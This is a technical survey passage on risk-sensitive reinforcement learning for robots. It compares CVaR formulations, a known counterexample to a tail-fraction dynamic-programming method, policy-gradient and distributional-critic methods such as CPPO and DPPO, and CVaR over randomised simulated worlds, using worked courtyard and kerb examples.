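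The drawback of nested CVaR is the pessimism seen in the slip example. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, add that nested policies are harder to interpret, because the nested value need not match the tail of the overall returns. Static CVaR is the right quantity for a question such as "how bad are the worst 5% of crossings?", but it is hard to compute.

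### Adding the running cost to the state

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula offers one way to do so. CVaR is already a minimum over the threshold $w$, and the designer wants to minimise over policies π as well, so the two minimisations can trade places:

$$\min_\pi \text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_w \left\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha} \min_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[(Z-w)^+\right] \right\}$$

With $w$ fixed, the inner problem is an ordinary expected-cost problem in which the only penalty comes at the end of the run and equals the amount by which the total cost exceeds $w$. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that the best action depends only on the ordinary state and the remaining budget, so it is enough to add this one number to the state. The budget starts at $w$, and each step subtracts that step's cost (and divides by γ if there is discounting).

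In the two courtyards, the best $w$ is 60. After a first crossing without a fall, the budget is 40. The slow gait costs exactly 40, so it adds no overshoot, while the fast gait adds 0.05 × 160 = 8 on average. After a fall, the budget is −140, so every further unit of cost counts in full, and the fast gait is better because its average cost is 29, compared with 40 for the slow gait.

The method is exact, but the budget is continuous, so a computer can only approximate the table of values. According to Chow and colleagues, Haskell and Jain's 2014 algorithm of this kind has to solve a non-convex problem through a series of linear approximations, and they proved only that it converges in the limit. The learning signal is also poor, because the robot gets no information about its tail cost until the run is over.

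### Adding the remaining tail fraction

Chow and colleagues took a different number as the extra state: the remaining tail fraction $y$, which is the reciprocal of the adversary's remaining budget. Their Bellman operator is

$$\mathbf{T}[V](x,y) = \min_a \left\{ C(x,a) + \gamma \max_{\xi} \sum_{x'} \xi(x')\, V\big(x', y\,\xi(x')\big)\, P(x'|x,a) \right\}$$

For each action, the adversary picks the worst factors ξ that a budget of $1/y$ permits. The tail fraction $y$ is then multiplied by the factor of the state that occurred, which gives the tail fraction for the next step. In the two courtyards, $y$ starts at 0.1. A fall has the factor 10, so $y$ becomes 1 and the robot minimises its average cost. A clean crossing has the factor 0.53, so $y$ drops to about 0.05 and the robot becomes very cautious. The resulting gaits are the same as with the running cost.

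The tail fraction is continuous too, but it always lies between 0 and 1. Chow and colleagues compute $V$ at selected values of $y$ and interpolate linearly between them. They interpolate the product $yV(x,y)$ instead of $V$ because $y$ times CVaR is piecewise linear in $y$ for a discrete cost distribution. For the fast gait it equals $200y$ up to $y = 0.05$ and $20y + 9$ beyond, so grid points at 0, 0.05 and 1 would reproduce it exactly. The product is also concave in $y$, which makes the adversary's choice a linear program that standard software solves reliably. Each sweep over the table shrinks the remaining error by a factor of γ. If each grid point is θ times the one before, they claim an interpolation error proportional to θ − 1, plus a tolerance for the region near zero.

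Chow and colleagues ran the calculation on their terrain map of 3,312 states with a discount factor of 0.95 and 21 grid points, which took about two hours. It produced policies for every starting cell and every α at once. As α fell, the paths became slightly longer and collisions rarer. The cautious policy in the test with displaced obstacles came from this calculation.

### The error in the tail-fraction method

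Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the method can be suboptimal however fine the grid. For eight years, researchers had treated it as optimal if the grid was fine enough. The counterexample has a single decision, and higher returns are better. A coin toss puts the agent in state 1 or state 2. In state 2 it receives 10. In state 1 it chooses between a safe action that returns 0 and a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The tail fraction is 0.5.

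The safe action gives returns of 0 and 10 with equal probability, so the worst half of runs averages 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so it averages −14. The best achievable CVaR is 0, but the tail-fraction method gives 4.

The discrepancy comes from the order of the choices. In CVaR, the adversary sees the policy before it reweights the outcomes. In the Bellman operator, the agent chooses its action after the adversary has set the weight on state 1. If the adversary puts all its weight on state 1, which is the worst case for the safe action, the agent switches to the gamble, whose average there is 40. The adversary does best with a weight of 0.6, at which both actions give 4. But no single policy can choose the safe action against one reweighting and the gamble against another.

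$$\max_\pi \min_\xi \;\le\; \min_\xi \max_\pi$$

The inequality always holds. Chow and colleagues assumed that its two sides were equal, which is true in the two courtyards but not in general. A finer grid does not close the gap, because the gap exists in the exact equations. The policy can be wrong as well as the value. At the compromise, the remaining tail fraction in state 1 is 0.6, where the gamble and the safe action both have a CVaR of 0. A program that breaks this tie the wrong way has a true CVaR of −14.

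Hau and colleagues list several later algorithms that inherit the mistake, as does an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. They suspect that it went unnoticed because the decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, which they prove independently. A similar scheme for the entropic value at risk is incorrect even for evaluating a fixed policy.

The correction contradicts Chow and colleagues' theorems about the optimal policy and the error bound. Proposition 1 is unaffected because it concerns a fixed policy, so the link between CVaR and model error still holds. The running-cost method is also unaffected, because it involves two minimisations and no adversary. The terrain-map results are still valid measurements of the two policies they tested, but the cautious policy may not have had the lowest possible CVaR at α = 0.11. Both the map and the counterexample are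 toy problems, and the size of the gap in a realistic robot task is unknown.

### Learning from sampled runs

A table of values works for a few thousand map cells. A legged robot has dozens of continuous sensor readings, so researchers usually adjust the weights of a policy network directly, using sampled runs. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, which Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) wrote, gives the basic recipe. The designer runs the current policy $N$ times and sorts the returns from worst to best. The return in position $\alpha N$ is the estimated value at risk, $\hat v$. Every run above it drops out. For each run $i$ below it, with return $R_i$, the designer computes the direction in weight space that would make its actions more probable, multiplies it by the shortfall $R_i - \hat v$, and averages:

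$$\nabla_\theta \text{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat v} (R_i - \hat v) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ for the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The shortfall is negative, so the update makes the actions of bad runs less probable, and the worst runs have the largest effect on it.

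Subtracting $\hat v$ is essential here, whereas in ordinary policy gradients subtracting a constant from all returns only reduces noise. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor warn against applying the ordinary gradient to just the worst runs. If a fall returned 10 and a normal crossing 100, that method would make the fall more probable because its return is positive. The correct version accounts for the fact that changing the policy also changes which runs are among the worst. Its estimate is biased because the same runs are used to estimate the threshold, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

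The method wastes most of its data. At α = 0.1, nine runs in ten only help set the threshold. Greenberg and colleagues (2022) named a related problem "blindness to success". If a policy finds a safe route by chance in a few runs, those runs have good returns and fall outside the tail, so the policy learns which failures to avoid without learning from the runs that avoided them.

The update can also be zero. Suppose a batch has 20 crossings in the fast gait, each returning −20, or −200 if the robot falls. At α = 0.1, the threshold is the second-lowest return. If there is exactly one fall, its shortfall is 180 and the update is useful. If there are no falls, every shortfall is zero, and so is the update. If there are two or more, the threshold is −200, no run lies below it, and the update is again zero. Only 38% of such batches give a nonzero update. Real returns vary more than this, but a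 policy at the start of training falls in nearly every run and has much the same problem.

Most gradient methods also search only for policies that depend on the current state and not on the cost accumulated so far. In the two-courtyard example, this rules out the best plan if the robot's state no longer shows that it fell, though the best remaining plan is only slightly worse (150 against 144.5).

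### Getting more from each run

Greenberg and colleagues addressed this by changing the conditions under which the runs take place. Their sampler, based on the cross-entropy method, steers data collection towards high-risk scenarios so that more of the runs are informative. For a simulated robot, this could mean drawing slippery floors more often. The designer needs at least partial control over the environment's randomness, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real courtyard. Luo and Delage (2026) left the method out of their comparison in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* because of this requirement.

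Other researchers keep the ordinary sampling and change the reward. Return capping, which Mead and colleagues proposed in 2025, follows from the formula with the threshold. If the designer knows $q^*$, the value at risk of the CVaR-optimal policy, then maximising CVaR is the same as maximising the average of the return capped at $q^*$. The cap removes any benefit from doing better than $q^*$, but every run still enters the average. The capped return can also be split into a reward for each step, $\min(k_t, q^*) - \min(k_{t-1}, q^*)$, where $k_t$ is the return collected up to step $t$. These rewards add up to the capped total, so ordinary algorithms can use all the data.

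In the single courtyard, the slow gait is the best policy and always returns −40, so the cap is −40. The capped average is then −48 for the fast gait and −40 for the slow one, and training correctly selects the slow gait. But a designer has to know the best policy to know this cap. If the cap is instead −20, the fast gait's own value at risk, the capped average is −29 for the fast gait and −40 for the slow one, and training wrongly selects the fast gait.

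Luo and Delage use the fact that CVaR at α is the average of the values at risk at all levels from 0 to α. Hau and colleagues proved that value at risk does have a valid step-by-step decomposition, because the split of the tail fraction is itself a maximisation and can be swapped in order with the choice of policy. Luo and Delage therefore combine two gradients for the same objective, the sampled CVaR gradient and one built on quantiles. The second needs a network that predicts the quantiles of the future return from each state. Each run starts with a level drawn at random between 0 and α, and the network predicts the return at that level. After every reward, the algorithm calculates how much more return the run needs to reach that prediction, and finds the quantile level of that amount in the new state. An action gets a high score if the outcome exceeds the predicted quantile. Every step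 of every run, including successful runs, produces an update.

They tested this on three simulated problems, updating the policy after every 20 runs and repeating each experiment with 10 random seeds. In a small maze, each step gave a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gave 10. One cell on the shortest route gave a random reward with a standard deviation of 30. With α set to 0.1, the plain CVaR gradient never learned a reasonable policy, because the lowest returns from exploratory runs were too similar. Return capping, which was given the correct cap, learned to reach the goal but did not settle on the safe detour with every seed. The quantile method quickly learned to take the safe detour with every seed.

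In a lunar-lander game at α = 0.2, touching down on the right half of the ground added noise with a standard deviation of 100, and only the quantile method learned to land on the left nearly every time. On an inverted pendulum, the plain CVaR gradient avoided the noisy region but learned slowly, while return capping learned fast but did not avoid the region consistently.

These tests are weak evidence of how a robot would perform in an unfamiliar world. Luo and Delage created the risk by adding zero-mean noise to the reward, and they kept the physics the same in training and testing. The policy was therefore prepared for unlucky reward draws but not for a wrong friction coefficient. Luo and Delage left out two standard walking simulations because a policy there can earn a high return while wandering near its starting point, which makes it unclear what risk-averse behaviour would be. They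 also have no proof that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point, although the weight on the quantile term can fall to zero during training, which leaves the plain CVaR gradient.

Muni and colleagues keep Bäuerle and Ott's running budget but change the reward to give a more useful learning signal. In the original method the reward comes only at the end of a run, so in tasks without a fixed end every step's reward is zero. The value of a state is then the discounted value of the next one, and a value of zero everywhere satisfies that equation. Bäuerle and Ott's method converges to the right answer only from a restricted set of initial values, and there is no obvious way to enforce that restriction on a neural network. Muni and colleagues subtract the current overshoot from the value function, so the reward for each step becomes the change in the overshoot. With a budget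 of 60, a fall that costs 200 brings an immediate penalty of 140, while a clean crossing that costs 20 brings none. The total reward changes only by a known constant, so the optimal policy is unchanged.

The paper proves that the new Bellman operator converges to the right answer from any bounded starting guess, and that the budget need only range over a bounded interval. It discretises this interval and bounds the resulting error. Because the budget is part of the state, a single calculation covers every α and nobody has to guess a cap. The paper reports that its value-iteration and Q-learning algorithms learned CVaR-sensitive policies in experiments. Q-learning compares all available actions in each state, which suits a short list of moves better than continuous joint targets, so this line of work is still some way from controlling a walking robot.

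### Keeping the average as the objective

All of these methods maximise CVaR alone, which can make a policy too timid to be useful. Ying and colleagues turn CVaR into a constraint instead. Their algorithm, CVaR-Proximal-Policy-Optimization (CPPO), maximises the average return $J$ on the condition that the CVaR of the return stays above a floor β:

$$\max_\theta J(\pi_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CVaR}_\alpha(D) \ge \beta$$

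where $D$ is the return of a run. (Their α is the confidence level, so a tail fraction of 0.1 appears in their paper as 0.9.)

A constraint on a neural network is awkward to enforce directly, so they use a Lagrangian, which replaces it with a price λ for breaking it:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \min_{\theta,\,\eta}\; -J(\pi_\theta) + \lambda \left( \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\left[(\eta - D)^+\right] - \eta + \beta \right)$$

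The expression in brackets is the amount by which CVaR falls short of the floor, written using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with a threshold η on returns. After each batch of runs, CPPO updates η, λ and the policy. It moves η until a fraction α of runs lies below it. The multiplier λ rises while CVaR is under the floor and falls towards zero when CVaR is above it. The policy follows the usual PPO update, plus a term that makes the actions in runs below η less probable, in proportion to λ and to how far each run falls below η. The policy still learns from successful runs through the PPO term, so CPPO is less prone to blindness to success than a pure CVaR gradient.

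CPPO updates the floor β during training, because a fixed value makes little sense when returns rise a hundredfold. It sets β to the average return of the worst runs in the previous batch, taking a somewhat larger share of runs than α. Training therefore pushes the policy to keep its worst runs from falling far behind the rest, rather than to meet a safety level specified in advance.

Ying and colleagues prove a limit on how much the constraint can reduce average return. If no run can return more than $M$ and the best unconstrained policy averages $J_s$, the constrained policy averages at least $(J_s - (1-\alpha)M)/\alpha$. With $M$ = 100, α = 0.1 and $J_s$ = 95, this lower bound is 50. With $J_s$ = 90 it is zero, so the bound is informative only when the unconstrained policy's average return is close to the maximum.

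The CPPO paper bases its claim of robustness to changed dynamics on the bound described earlier, in which the loss in performance grows with the gap between the values of the best and worst states. It derives a similar bound for errors in the robot's sensors, which also grows with this gap and measures the size of the disturbance by how much it changes the policy's action probabilities. But CPPO neither measures the gap nor limits it directly, so the bounds motivate the algorithm without guaranteeing the robustness of any particular trained policy.

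The tests used five simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator, with 10 random seeds each. PG-CMDP is an earlier policy-gradient method with a CVaR constraint.

| Average return (± one standard deviation) | PPO | PG-CMDP | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,372 ± 301 | 7 ± 4 | 3,515 ± 247 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,245 ± 947 | 929 ± 563 | 3,681 ± 1,121 |
| Walker2d | 2,946 ± 944 | 597 ± 220 | 3,194 ± 648 |
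| Swimmer | 122 ± 8 | 55 ± 19 | 183 ± 46 |
| Hopper | 2,726 ± 886 | 1,039 ± 21 | 3,145 ± 158 |

CPPO had the highest average on every robot, but its lead over PPO exceeded the spread between seeds only on the swimmer. If both methods found their optimum, a constrained method should not achieve a higher average than an unconstrained one. Ying and colleagues suggest that penalising poor runs also helps the average. The tail penalty seems to help training here as much as it protects against poor runs.

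Ying and colleagues then changed the mass of four of the bodies, without retraining, and measured the average return again. Every method's return fell as the mass moved above or below its training value. CPPO kept higher returns than the others, most clearly on the swimmer and the hopper. Its advantage was also largest on those two bodies when they added Gaussian noise to the sensor readings. PG-CMDP and a basic policy gradient lost little, but only because their policies were already poor from every state.

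Among the learning methods above, these results are the most relevant to robots, because an error in mass is closer to a sim-to-real gap than noise in a reward is. However, Ying and colleagues report average returns, not the CVaR of the returns, so the tests do not show whether the worst runs improved. MuJoCo's physics is also deterministic, so the bad runs that CPPO penalised came from the starting pose or the policy's own random actions, which are only indirectly connected to a heavier body. All the tests took place in simulation, but researchers have since run a clipped variant of CVaR-constrained PPO on a physical four-legged robot.

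## Estimating tail risk at every step with a distributional critic

The basic CVaR policy gradient discards most of its data. A common alternative for robot policies is a distributional critic, which predicts the full distribution of future returns from the robot's current state. The algorithm can then compute a tail average at every time step, even in runs that end well. This critic fits easily into PPO, but the resulting policy does not, in general, have the best static CVaR.

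### Predicting quantiles instead of an average

A quantile critic outputs $N$ possible returns for each state, $\theta_1(s)$ to $\theta_N(s)$, instead of the single value that an ordinary critic outputs. The returns are ordered from worst to best, and each is assigned probability $1/N$. Their average is the ordinary value estimate.

The critic trains on a version of the Bellman equation that equates distributions. The future return $Z(s)$ has the same distribution as $r + \gamma Z(s')$, where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. Each transition supplies a set of targets, which are the critic's predictions for the next state, discounted and shifted by the reward. In quantile regression, the estimate of the 5% quantile moves down with strength 0.95 for each target below it and up with strength 0.05 for each target above it, so it settles where 5% of the targets lie below. The critic learns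 the plain distribution of returns under the current policy, and risk aversion is added only afterwards.

The number of quantiles limits how rare a failure the critic can represent. With ten quantiles, the predictions settle at the 5%, 15%, ..., 95% points of the distribution. If the fast gait fell in 4% of crossings, all ten predictions would be −20, the return of an ordinary crossing, and the critic would not represent the falls at any choice of α. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation* (Groom, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 quantiles, which lowers this limit to about 0.25%. *Value Flows* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that any finite set of quantiles misses fine structure in the distribution, and uses a generative model instead.

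### Reweighting the quantiles

A distortion function $g$ turns the predicted quantiles into a cautious value estimate. It maps each cumulative probability between 0 and 1 to a new one, and the weight of a quantile is the increase in $g$ across its slice of probability:

$$V_g(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left[ g\!\left(\tfrac{k}{N}\right) - g\!\left(\tfrac{k-1}{N}\right) \right] \theta_k(s)$$

For CVaR, $g(\tau) = \min(\tau/\alpha,\, 1)$, which gives equal weight to the worst fraction α of the quantiles and none to the rest. The Wang distortion, which comes from insurance pricing, is $g(\tau) = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) + \beta)$, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It gives some weight to every quantile. A positive β shifts weight towards bad outcomes, a negative β shifts it towards good outcomes, and β = 0 gives the ordinary mean. If returns are normally distributed, the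 Wang distortion gives the mean minus β standard deviations.

In this invented example, a critic with ten quantiles evaluates a robot standing in front of a kerb, and then the same robot with one foot on the kerb.

| Quantile | Facing the kerb | One foot on the kerb | Weight, CVaR at α = 0.2 | Weight, Wang at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 8 | −10 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
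| 3 | 9 | 12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 10 | 16 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 10 | 17 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 11 | 17 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 10 (best) | 12 | 19 | 0 | 0.01 |

The distributional version of PPO only replaces $V$ with $V_g$ in $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. With no reward for the step itself and no discounting, δ is the difference between the two value estimates:

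| Weighting | Facing the kerb | One foot on the kerb | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 8.5 | −4 | −12.5 |
| Wang, β = 1 | 9.0 | 2.9 | −6.1 |
| Wang, β = −1 | 11.0 | 16.9 | +5.9 |

Risk-neutral training makes the step up more likely, and both cautious weightings make it less likely. Under CVaR, the preference flips at α = 0.7, where both states have a value of 9.43.

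The right level of caution depends on the situation, so Schneider and colleagues also make the risk parameter an input to the policy. The simulator draws a new random value with each new speed command, so one network learns the whole range of behaviour. An operator can then make the robot more cautious on a staircase without retraining it. The researchers trained on α between 0 and 1 for CVaR and β between −1.5 and 1.5 for the Wang risk measure, and found that the behaviour kept changing in the same direction well outside those ranges.

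*Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) uses the same risk-adjusted advantage with CVaR. The reasoning is that sudden terrain changes, pushes and unknown loads bring large penalties, which show up in the lowest quantiles.

### What the method optimises

The critic predicts only the return from the current state onward, so its estimate doesn't account for whether a run is already among the worst. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) shows how much this can matter for methods that pick the action whose predicted return has the best CVaR. The numbers below are illustrative because the paper's counterexamples are in general form.

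A robot slips with probability 0.3 and earns 1 if it doesn't. After a slip it can stop and earn 0.05, or try to recover, which earns 1 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise. The tail fraction is 0.2, so the static CVaR is the average over the worst fifth of runs. If the robot always tries to recover, 9% of runs earn nothing and the static CVaR is 0.55. But after a slip the critic estimates the tail of only the remaining return. The worst fifth of recovery attempts earns nothing, which is less than 0.05, so the robot stops. Then 30% of runs earn 0.05, and the static CVaR drops to 0.05.

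Although nested CVaR would also make the robot stop, Lim and Malik's other counterexample shows that the method does not optimise nested CVaR. Suppose that the robot can either stay put for a guaranteed reward of 0.05 or set out, and that it must try to recover if it sets out and slips. The critic estimates a 9% chance of earning nothing from setting out, which gives a CVaR of 0.55, so the robot sets out. Nested CVaR takes the worst fifth at each of the two steps. The worst fifth of first steps are all slips, and the worst fifth of recoveries are all failures, so setting out is worth nothing and the robot should stay put.

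Muni and colleagues count Schneider and colleagues' method among those that are optimal for neither kind of CVaR. However, Lim and Malik's proof covers methods that rank actions by CVaR, and PPO with a quantile critic differs slightly because its critic evaluates states, not actions.

Because of how δ is defined, this method ignores risk that is resolved within a single time step. Suppose a whole courtyard crossing took one step. The critic's estimate for the starting state would be the same for both gaits, so subtracting it would shift both advantages equally. The gaits would then differ only in their average sampled outcomes, −29 for the fast gait and −40 for the slow one, and PPO would favour the fast gait at every α. The critic makes the policy cautious only when a risky action first leads to a state whose outcome is still uncertain, such as having one foot on the kerb. Most falls of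 a legged robot probably develop over many time steps, so this may matter little for walking, but a sudden loss of grip is closer to the single-step case.

Observed rewards further weaken the risk aversion. PPO's advantage sums δ over many steps, and a parameter λ sets how quickly it shifts from observed rewards to the critic's estimates. Groom and colleagues use λ = 0.95, which shifts 5% of the remaining weight to the critic's estimates at each step. At 30 steps per second, rewards from roughly the first half second of movement therefore count mostly as a plain average.

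Groom and colleagues class this family of methods as dynamic risk, which means nested CVaR when the risk measure is CVaR. The label fits poorly because a nested calculation uses the risk-adjusted value of the next state in the target for the current one, whereas their critic learns from undistorted returns.

Lim and Malik also propose a fix that combines the quantile critic with a running budget like Bäuerle and Ott's. The robot starts with the action whose predicted return has the best CVaR, and stores the value at risk of that return as its starting budget. At each later step it chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the updated budget, which it computes from the same quantiles. They prove that this recovers the best policy from a correct critic if that policy is unique and depends only on the current state. Whether training converges to such a critic is unknown.

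On the Atari game Asterix, with α = 0.25, 30 million training steps and three random seeds, the repaired method gave the most concentrated returns and the best CVaR. The usual method did worse than risk-neutral training on both average return and CVaR, the measure it was meant to improve. This was one game with a fairly short training run, but it shows that acting on the critic's estimate of tail risk does not necessarily improve the tail of the actual returns.

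### The part of the model-error guarantee that survives

The dual form of CVaR applies to any distribution, including the one the critic predicts. If the prediction is accurate, the CVaR estimate for a state is the lowest average future return from that state across all worlds where no continuation of the run is more than 1/α times as likely as in the simulator. This limit applies afresh at each state, so the worst-case worlds behind the estimates at successive steps may differ. The trained policy is not guaranteed to have a better worst-case average return than a risk-neutral one.

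A designer can still recover the guarantee by freezing the trained policy, running it many times in a simulator with random dynamics, and computing the CVaR of the complete runs. This works because Chow and colleagues' Proposition 1 holds for any fixed policy.

The Wang distortion can increase the weight of a rare failure by more than CVaR does, because its factor keeps growing as outcomes get rarer, while CVaR's is capped at 1/α. At β = 1, a failure with a 1% probability counts as about 9%, and one with a 0.1% probability counts as about 1.8%. This gives more protection when the simulator greatly underestimates a rare failure, but none against a failure that never occurs in simulation.

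Groom and colleagues concede that trusting the critic's distribution means assuming that all the uncertainty is randomness in the world. Domain randomisation relaxes this assumption, because the low-friction worlds fill the lower quantiles of a critic that cannot observe the friction. If the critic received the true friction as an input, which is a common way to speed up training, it would predict a separate, narrower distribution for each world, and its tail would no longer cover the differences between worlds.

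*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation* (2022) links risk to model error more loosely. It considers an adversary that can alter the dynamics within a set divergence from the model, and shows that subtracting a multiple of the return's standard deviation approximates the worst case. A distributional critic provides the standard deviation. The paper reports robustness to changed dynamics in MuJoCo, but the standard deviation penalises unusually good runs as well as bad ones.

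### Walking robots in simulation

In *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Singh, Zhang and Chen made an early attempt to close the sim-to-real gap with a distributional critic. Their critic generates 51 sample returns for a state and an action, and the policy follows the gradient of the samples' CVaR. Because the critic takes the action as an input, it can account for single-step risks. They trained three simulated walkers, then added Gaussian noise to the motor forces at several strengths and ran each policy 1,000 times.

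On the two-legged BipedalWalker, every cautious policy beat the risk-neutral one at every noise level. The best policy on the HalfCheetah was trained to maximize the average of the worst 90% of returns, and the best on the Walker2d the average of the worst 50%. (The paper lists these as α = 0.1 and 0.5 because its α is the share of returns left out.) Mild caution worked best, and the right amount depended on the robot. Because motor noise is a random disturbance, these results are better evidence of robustness to randomness than of robustness to errors in the modelled mass or friction.

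Schneider and colleagues applied the idea to a realistic model of the ANYmal with their algorithm, Distributional Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), training on seven types of terrain with ten levels of difficulty each. DPPO builds the critic's targets by working backwards from the end of a batch of steps, discounting the critic's predictions and adding each observed reward. It then trains the critic to minimise the energy distance between its predictions and the targets. This measure compares the gaps between predictions and targets with the gaps within each set, and it is zero only when the two distributions match.

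The first experiment tested whether the new critic reduced performance. Across ten policies per algorithm, the average returns after 20,000 iterations were 27.62 for DPPO, 27.86 for PPO and 21.1 for DSAC, an earlier distributional method. DPPO roughly matched PPO using settings that other researchers had tuned for PPO. DSAC never learned to walk properly, so predicting a distribution does not guarantee success. DPPO used the plain average of its quantiles in this comparison, so the results show only that the distributional critic did not reduce performance, and don't measure the benefit of caution.

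On a simulated obstacle course, the shortest route went down stairs with 25 cm steps, over a 55 cm barrier and into a pit 85 cm deep. With the risk parameter set to risk-seeking, the robot walked faster and usually got over the barrier, but it fell on the stairs in most attempts and often crashed in the pit. With a risk-averse setting, it came down the stairs safely every time and did not attempt the barrier or the pit.

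Schneider and colleagues then tested variants of the design, training only one policy for each because their computing power was limited. They replaced the loss function, shortened the stretch of observed rewards in the targets, and replaced Wang with CVaR. They also trained two PPO baselines that expressed risk by rescaling the rewards. The original Wang version had the highest return and the CVaR version had the lowest. They suggest that ignoring part of the distribution may have made the CVaR version's training less stable.

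This is thin evidence against CVaR, because it comes from a single training run scored by average return in a deterministic test environment, which does not measure protection in the tail. It is odder that the average return generally rose as the policies became more cautious, although they tracked the commanded speed less closely. The more cautious policies terminated early less often, and bold actions that frequently failed did not earn enough extra reward to compensate, so at this level of difficulty avoiding falls was largely a way to raise the average too. The Wang version also ran on a physical ANYmal.

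*Beyond Expected Value* (2026) reports a similar pattern in nature reserve planning. A quantile critic improved PPO, but adding a CVaR objective did not help, because the simulated disturbances produced too little variation in outcomes for the tail to matter.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, also criticise CVaR for discarding most of the predicted distribution. They note that many navigation systems fix α for a whole run in training but vary it on deployment, for example by lowering it near obstacles, so the policy gets little training in changing its caution mid-run. They instead draw random weights for all the quantiles at each decision during training, and make the weights more uniform as training goes on, which brings the learned values back towards the risk-neutral ones. On deployment,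 the robot chooses the action that scores best under the least favourable weights in a set. They report fewer collisions and more successes across several simulated environments.

### A mobile manipulator with a depth camera

Groom and colleagues applied DPPO to a simulated Toyota HSR, a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot had to act on images from a depth camera on its head. Rendering those images takes so much memory that the researchers could simulate only 256 robots at once, compared with 4,096 without images. A policy that learned directly from the images made no progress.

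They therefore trained in two stages. A teacher policy first learned with DPPO from information that a real robot would lack, including an exact scan of the heights around it. A student policy then learned to reproduce the teacher's actions from depth images. For the first 600 episodes, the teacher drove the robot while the student learned to interpret the images. After that, the student drove, and the teacher supplied the correct action for each situation the student encountered. Both policies received the risk parameter as an input.

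In the first task, the robot had to reach a target point among fixed obstacles and a randomly moving cylinder. In the second, it had to grasp a cube on a table and lift it to a goal position. The policies ran 800 times per setting, 25 times in each of 32 environments. The cautious students performed about as well overall as risk-neutral ones. In the navigation task, the gap in reward between teacher and student stayed roughly constant across risk settings, which suggests that the student copied the teacher's sensitivity to risk as well as its movements.

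The clearest evidence of better worst cases comes from a difficult version of the picking task, with the cube near the limit of the robot's reach. Over 800 runs, the students with risk-averse Wang settings had a higher average return in their worst 20% of runs. Risk-seeking students had a higher average over all runs but varied more. They grasped sooner, which left more time to collect reward at the goal, but some of the hurried grasps were poor. All of these tests were in simulation, and Groom and colleagues call trials on a physical robot a critical next step.

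When they replaced the Wang risk measure with CVaR, they could not train a policy for the picking task. They attribute this to well-documented difficulties in training CVaR policies, but they cite only Schneider and colleagues' paper, which used a single training run. Ordinary PPO also failed on the task, while DPPO with a plain average succeeded, so the task was hard for reasons other than risk. In navigation, CVaR training worked, but performance collapsed when they set α below 0.05.

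They suspect that the critic's estimates become too noisy when so few quantiles count. The value estimate uses ten of the critic's 200 outputs at α = 0.05 and two at α = 0.01, and those outputs describe rare events, of which the critic has seen few examples. The Wang policies also behaved less consistently at β = 1 and β = −1, the extremes of their training range.

The critic may add to the problem because it does not receive the risk parameter, so it predicts a single distribution of returns for bold and cautious robots together. Its lowest quantiles may then mostly reflect failures of the bold robots and overstate the danger to a robot on a cautious setting.

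## Taking the tail over many simulated robots

Domain randomisation includes heavy robots and slippery floors in the simulated runs, but ordinary training averages over all of them. A designer can instead train on the worst-performing fraction of the simulated robots.

### Protection against a wrong belief

The designers start with a belief $P$, a probability distribution over physical parameters $p$ such as mass and friction. Let $C(\pi,p)$ be the average cost of policy π over many runs in the world with parameters $p$. CVaR over worlds is the average of $C$ in the worst fraction α of worlds, and the dual form applies to it as it does to any distribution:

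$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[C(\pi,p)\big] = \max_{Q \,\le\, P/\alpha} \; \mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\big[C(\pi,p)\big]$$

Here $Q$ is any probability distribution over worlds that gives no group of worlds more than 1/α times its probability under $P$. At α = 0.1, even if the designers underestimated the probability of slippery floors by a factor of ten, the real average cost cannot exceed the CVaR.

Suppose nine in ten plausible courtyards are fairly dry and one in ten is slippery. The fast gait has a fall rate of 2% in a dry courtyard and 32% in a slippery one. Its overall fall rate is still 5% and its average cost is still 29, but it costs 23.6 on average in a dry courtyard and 77.6 in a slippery one. At α = 0.1, its CVaR over worlds is 77.6, so the slow gait, at 40, is better. The same holds for any α below about 0.33. At that threshold, the designers act as if the chance of a slippery courtyard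 were 30% instead of 10%.

The simulator draws the mass once and keeps it for the whole run, so a wrong mass counts against the budget only once, not at each of a thousand time steps. This is the main advantage over reweighting the transitions of a single simulator.

A physical robot has one exact mass, but a belief spread over a range gives any exact value a probability of zero. The bound therefore applies to groups of worlds. At α = 0.1, it limits the average cost over any group with at least 10% probability under the belief, but a single robot within the group can do worse. The bound does not apply to worlds outside the belief's range.

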